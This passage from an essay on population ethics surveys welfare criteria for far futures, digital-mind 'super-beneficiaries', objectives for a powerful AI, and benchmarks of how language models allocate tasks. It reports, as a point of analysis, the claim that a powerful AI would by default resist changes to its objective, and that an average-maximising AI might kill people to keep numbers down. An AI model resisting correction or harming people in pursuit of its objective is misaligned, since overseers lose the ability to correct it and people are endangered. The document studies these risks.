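where t is the number of periods from now, M is the risk of extinction per period and g is the rate of population growth. If θ is 0, population size doesn't matter, and if θ is 1, welfare counts in proportion to the number of people. With M and g both at 1 per cent, the weights after 100 periods are:

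| View | θ | Weight after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.37 |
| Halfway between | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1 | 0.99 |

The average version sums the averages for each period, much as Grill's sum of averages does for each year of birth, so it differs from the average view used elsewhere. If the population stays the same size, all three versions give the same weights, and only the risk of extinction reduces those weights.

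Growiec and Prettner conclude, paradoxically, that the greater people think the risk of extinction is, the less weight they give to the future, and so the less reason they have to prevent extinction. This is right about temporary protection. Removing one percentage point of risk this century gains about one expected century if later centuries each carry a 1 per cent risk, but only a tenth of a century if they each carry a 10 per cent risk. Lasting protection is different, because lowering the risk from 2 to 1 per cent in every century doubles the expected length of the future from 50 to 100 centuries. Growiec and Prettner allow for an exception of this kind when people believe that an intervention will lower the risk.

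### Futures without an end

If generations continue for ever, the total view may be unable to rank futures because their totals can both be infinite. This happens if every generation has a welfare of 1 in one future and 2 in another. Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, proposes ranking such futures by their long-run average, which is the number that the average welfare of the first T generations approaches as T grows. If generations alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, the long-run average is 0.5.

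Ranking infinite futures by their long-run average treats generations equally, but it ignores anything that happens to only a finite number of them. The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking of infinite futures can satisfy the ordinary Pareto principle and also treat any two generations alike. Nakamura keeps equal treatment and continuity but weakens the Pareto principle, so that it requires a future to be ranked higher only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. If the first million generations live at −100 and everyone after them lives at 5, the long-run average is 5, the same as if every generation had lived at 5. If empty generations count as 0, a billion years of happiness followed by extinction is no better than extinction tomorrow.

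Some futures don't have a long-run average. Suppose one generation has a welfare of 1, the next ten have 0, the next hundred have 1, and so on, with each run ten times as long as the last. The running average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. Nakamura shows that a natural extension of the rule sets upper and lower bounds on the value of such a future, but doesn't give it a single value.

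Tarsney and Thomas suggest a different approach for choices that affect only finitely many people in an infinite universe. On the total view, we can add up the differences in each affected person's welfare between the options, counting non-existence as 0, and ignore everyone else. This would count the suffering of the first million generations in full. An averagist could do the same after subtracting a critical level, the average welfare of the unaffected people, from the welfare of each affected person who exists. To define that average, we would take averages over larger and larger regions of space and time, which would have to approach the same number wherever we started.

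## Powerful agents as beneficiaries and as decision-makers

On the total view, a future can be extremely valuable because vast numbers of people live in it, or because a few beings benefit far more than anyone else could. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism would seem to require everyone else to sacrifice everything to it. Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he thought that large numbers of people, which are easy to imagine, lead to similar results.

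### Beings that benefit more than humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may one day be able to build something like Nozick's monster. They use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, and describe nine ways in which digital minds might have the advantage over humans:

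| Feature | Possible advantage |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | A computer can copy an adult mind almost at once |
| Cost of living | The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year |
| Speed | A fast mind could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | Boredom and tolerance need not cut enjoyment short |
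| Range of pleasure | Joys could be as intense as the worst pains, or more so |
| Easy preferences | A mind could want only that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Strong preferences | A mind's wants could be stronger than any human's, if we can compare them |
| Objective goods | A mind could have deeper friendships, more knowledge and a spotless moral record |
| Size | A much larger or smaller mind might get more welfare from each unit of resources |

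Some of these advantages depend on what welfare is. The mind that wants fourteen stars has an excellent life on a simple preference account, but a hedonist would see nothing good in it. The argument about the range of pleasure is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its future offspring within seconds in a fire, while no single meal or mating offers a comparable gain, so natural selection would have favored intense pain more than intense pleasure. Engineers would not face this constraint, so extreme bliss seems possible, though the argument doesn't show how to produce it.

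The powerful agents in Concentrated are fairly modest super-beneficiaries. The total and average views rank this future above Shared because the agents gain more than the humans lose. Even if every human's welfare in Concentrated fell from 3 to −0.9, making their lives worse than no life at all, the total would be 91 billion, still above the 90 billion in Shared.

Shared is better under maximin because only gains to the worst off count. But maximin has its own version of the utility monster, since it can require giving almost everything to a being that gains very little from it. Suppose a human gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of income, a digital mind gets 0.01, and there are 60 units of income to divide between them. Maximin requires giving the digital mind about 59.4 units, which leaves each with a welfare of about 0.6.

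Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to public support and scarce resources, so humans could lose out without anyone violating their rights.

### Uncertainty about whether digital minds have welfare

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but not everyone agrees. Someone who accepts the total view could allow for this doubt by multiplying the agents' welfare by the probability p that they have any. In billions, the expected total is 30 + 100p for Concentrated and 80 + 10p for Shared, so Concentrated is better only if p is above about 56 per cent.

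This gives humans less protection than it seems to. If each agent in Concentrated would have a welfare of 10,000 instead of 100, a probability just above 0.5 per cent would be enough. As with other kinds of fanaticism, a large enough possible gain makes up for almost any doubt. But ignoring the possibility that digital minds have welfare is also dangerous, because if they do, treating them as tools could be a moral catastrophe.

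Some beings might also have a higher moral status than humans, so that their suffering would matter more than the same amount of human suffering. Shulman and Bostrom call these beings super-patients. Many philosophers deny that anyone can have a higher status than a human being, and a criterion that recognised such a status would violate anonymity.

### Copies and counting heads

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the idea that a single digital mind might benefit more than a human with the idea that many digital minds might collectively outweigh humans. Copying a mind increases the number of such minds but doesn't make any of them better at turning resources into welfare.

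It is useful to distinguish efficient beings from numerous ones because different rules are vulnerable to each. The total view favours both. A rule that gives everyone an equal share or an equal vote is unaffected by how much anyone benefits, but it is very sensitive to copying. Suppose a welfare fund of 1,000 units gives 100 each to ten humans, who need 50 each to survive. If 990 digital minds join, each needing only half a unit, an equal share falls to 1. The digital minds live comfortably while the humans starve, and the humans can't change the scheme because the digital minds have 99 per cent of the votes.

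Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing limits on digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their votes with their duplicates. Similar limits on digital minds may then be acceptable.

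Splitting a vote among copies works best when a mind chooses to copy itself. It does little to stop a company from creating thousands of different minds that already agree with it. It is also hard to reconcile with a principle Shulman and Bostrom recommend, that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. A copy gets only a fraction of a vote, even though it didn't choose to be a copy.

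### Dividing the world

Humans could avoid these conflicts by never creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has similarly argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating "posthumans". Someone who thinks we have no duty to create happy people can agree, since failing to create super-beneficiaries wrongs nobody and creating them may harm people who already exist. But this argument no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist. A simple utilitarian would then transfer all resources to them and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful.

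Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's division of the galaxies, the compromise works because one side always wants more, while the other soon has nearly all it wants.

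Making the compromise last is the harder problem, because the humans' small share would still produce more welfare if it went to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to design people's preferences to secure their consent. Most of us would be troubled, for example, by a plan to engineer children's genes so that the children would support existing institutions.

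### Choosing an objective for a powerful AI

If AI systems make most important decisions, the objective their designers choose could determine which future comes about. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, an economic model of AI risk, compare three objectives for an AI that has taken over these decisions. A Benthamite AI maximises total welfare, a Millian AI maximises average welfare, and a Rawlsian AI maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. All three are special cases of a formula that gives each moment the value

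N^ν × u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ))

N is the number of people, each c is one person's consumption, and u converts consumption into welfare. The population parameter ν runs from 0 to 1, with higher values giving more weight to population size. The inequality parameter μ is at most 1, with lower values giving more weight to people who consume little. The Benthamite case has both parameters at 1, the Millian case has μ at 1 and ν at 0, and the Rawlsian case has ν at 0 and μ approaching negative infinity. The AI adds up these values over time, discounting later ones and allowing for the risk of extinction.

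As written, the bracket adds up people's consumption instead of averaging it. In the Millian case, ten people who consume 1 unit each therefore score the same as five who consume 2 each, which is not the average view. We can fix this by dividing the sum inside the bracket by N. If we also use the welfare figures for the four futures in place of u and consumption, the best future is:

| | ν = 0 | ν = 1 |
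|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Concentrated | Vast |
| μ falling without limit | Shared | Vast |

Vast ranks first once ν exceeds about 0.54 in the top row and about 0.46 in the bottom row. Although maximin alone ranks Vast last, combining it with a moderate concern for numbers puts Vast first. A designer who wants to avoid Vast therefore can't rely on aversion to inequality.

Growiec and Prettner expect a Benthamite AI to bring about the Repugnant Conclusion, and a Millian AI to keep the population small by means ranging from birth control to killing. Killing is a worry because their formula includes only the people alive at each moment. They cite Grill's version of the average view for the Millian case, but Grill counts each life in the year it begins, which avoids rewarding early deaths.

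They conclude that even an AI that aims at human welfare could be bad for many people, because its parameters will differ from the ones those people would choose. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power raises the same difficulty, since someone has to set its parameters. A mistake could also be permanent. Growiec and Prettner expect a powerful AI to resist changes to its objective by default, because any change would be a setback by the standard of its current objective.

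Designers can also combine criteria. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of what the system does.

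They also look for methods that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. This matters for super-beneficiaries, because a being that gets more by claiming to benefit more has an incentive to exaggerate. One such method picks a person at random and does what that person wants. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a digital mind could still gain by copying itself. If it shared the world with one human, making nine copies that want the same thing would raise its side's chance of being picked from a half to ten elevenths.

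### How language models divide work

In the veil-of-ignorance experiment by Weidinger and colleagues, people chose a principle for an AI to follow. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how language models allocate tasks without being given a principle. Each of 20 models assigned maths problems and factual questions to 12 smaller models of varying ability. Each task represented a work opportunity, so a recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it received. Giving more tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers but left the others with little to do.

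Shi and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to their cost. They measured fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means that everyone received equally many tasks. The overall score is roughly the product of the two. They also scored some simple rules for comparison:

| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
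| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose from the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian leaning. All 20 models shared tasks less equally than random choice would. But none reached 60 per cent of the efficiency of a simple rule that favoured efficient recipients, so some of the inequality may reflect poor judgment rather than a utilitarian leaning. The lower-scoring models tended to rely on recipients' initial ratings more than their actual results.

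Calling this leaning "utilitarian" is also misleading. If tasks make recipients better off, giving a task to one recipient instead of another doesn't change total welfare. Favouring able recipients increases the total only if their correct answers also benefit someone.

The models' choices changed easily. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choices in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models, while appeals to fairness as a value raised it by only 0.02. Shi and colleagues think the underlying leaning is resilient because most models stayed below 0.6 even then. But in their figures, five of the ten exceeded 0.6 when offered rewards, although none became as fair as random choice. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but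 the results are still a reason to choose a criterion deliberately rather than rely on a model's default behaviour.

### When criteria agree

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. In 39 per cent of cases, the models did not choose the action that would maximise total welfare. In scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, they chose it from 2 per cent of the time (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 98 per cent (Claude 4.5 Opus). Changing the game, for example by adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31 per cent.

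Cobben and colleagues considered three ways of identifying the best outcome: the sum of the players' payoffs, the lower of the two payoffs, and the product of the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs. These agreed in 90 per cent of scenarios, and disagreed only in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down but the worst result comes if neither does. Some invented payoffs show how this happens:

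| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both back down | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 169 |
| Only one backs down | 5 and 1 | 6 | 1 | 165 |
| Neither backs down | −10 and −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The first two outcomes tie on the sum, while both players backing down is best on the other measures. The disagreement is minor, but it would be much larger if the player who stood firm could get 100 instead of 5. Letting that player win would then be better by the sum (101 to 6) and the product (1,210 to 169), while both backing down would still be better by the lower payoff.

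The benchmark rules out cases like this by keeping every payoff between −10 and 10 and putting both players in the same strategic position. It always has two players, so the total and average views can't disagree. Choices about the far future may involve very unequal parties, super-beneficiaries and people who will exist only if we choose a particular option. Agreement in these games is therefore reassuring for anyone designing an AI to avoid arms races, but it doesn't suggest that the criteria will agree about Shared, Concentrated and Vast.

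### Guiding AI by agreement

Salib and Goldstein propose using contracts to keep the peace between humans and AI systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI should also use the idea of a contract to decide how to treat people who disagree. The AI should look for terms that everyone affected would accept without deception, manipulation or coercion, because they expect to do better than they could with no agreement. The main attraction is that people with different values can accept the same terms, so nobody has to impose one view on everyone else.

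An AI can rarely bring everyone together to negotiate, so Levine and colleagues propose cheaper approximations. It might simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on. It should spend more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unfamiliar. One way to make this precise is to choose the method with the highest expected value of

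(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

This formula loses an advantage of Nash's bargaining solution, which doesn't depend on the units we use for each person's utility. Suppose a ready-made rule costs nothing and gives Ann and Ben gains of 4 each, while a simulated negotiation costs 6 and gives them 5 and 4. The rule scores 16 and the negotiation 20 − 6 = 14, so the AI should use the rule. If we measure Ann's utility in units one-tenth as large, her gains are multiplied by ten, the scores become 160 and 194, and the AI should simulate the negotiation instead.

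Super-beneficiaries raise a difficulty for contractualism. Shulman and Bostrom observe that under a bargaining approach, these beings would get no more than their bargaining power allows. But Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes close to "might makes right", and it gives no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable. Levine and colleagues suggest that when negotiation is too costly, a reasonable default might be to maximise welfare, counting everyone's equally. This protects the weak better, but it brings back the argument for giving super-beneficiaries almost everything.

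The approach seems most useful for everyday conflicts between people who can all speak for themselves and have roughly equal power. It is less helpful for deciding how many people should exist, because someone first has to decide who counts as a party.

### Keeping options open

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society should for now aim for viatopia rather than any particular final state. Viatopia is his term for a condition in which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. A society can prepare for a future it hasn't yet chosen, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education would help.

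MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Others would fix the most urgent problems one at a time, but this doesn't help people set priorities when many large problems arrive at once. Viatopians would first secure things that are useful for almost any aim, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. They would also try to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

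Uncertainty about the right criterion makes this attractive. If an AI would resist later changes to its objective, there is a strong case for waiting before giving it one meant to be permanent. But even MacAskill's list isn't neutral, because someone who thinks settling other planets would mostly spread suffering may not want society to have the technology to do it.

Delay also benefits whoever holds power in the meantime. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill says that power should be widely distributed. He thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and be less likely to improve them, because nobody could argue back. He acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk prefer to concentrate power, because any of many groups could cause a catastrophe. Anyone planning a period of reflection therefore has to decide who governs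 during it, and that decision could determine whose values prevail.

How much is lost by waiting also depends on the criterion. If humanity could last ten million centuries, a delay of one century loses about a ten-millionth of the possible total, so on the total view even a tiny improvement in the final choice would justify the delay. But people who live through that century in Fallback have a welfare of 2 for their whole lives, when they could have had 8 in Shared. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist would want to move much sooner.

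Some options may also close. If the powerful agents can get 6 without an agreement and use the time to raise that to 60, they will refuse Shared, even if everyone else has by then concluded that it is the best future.
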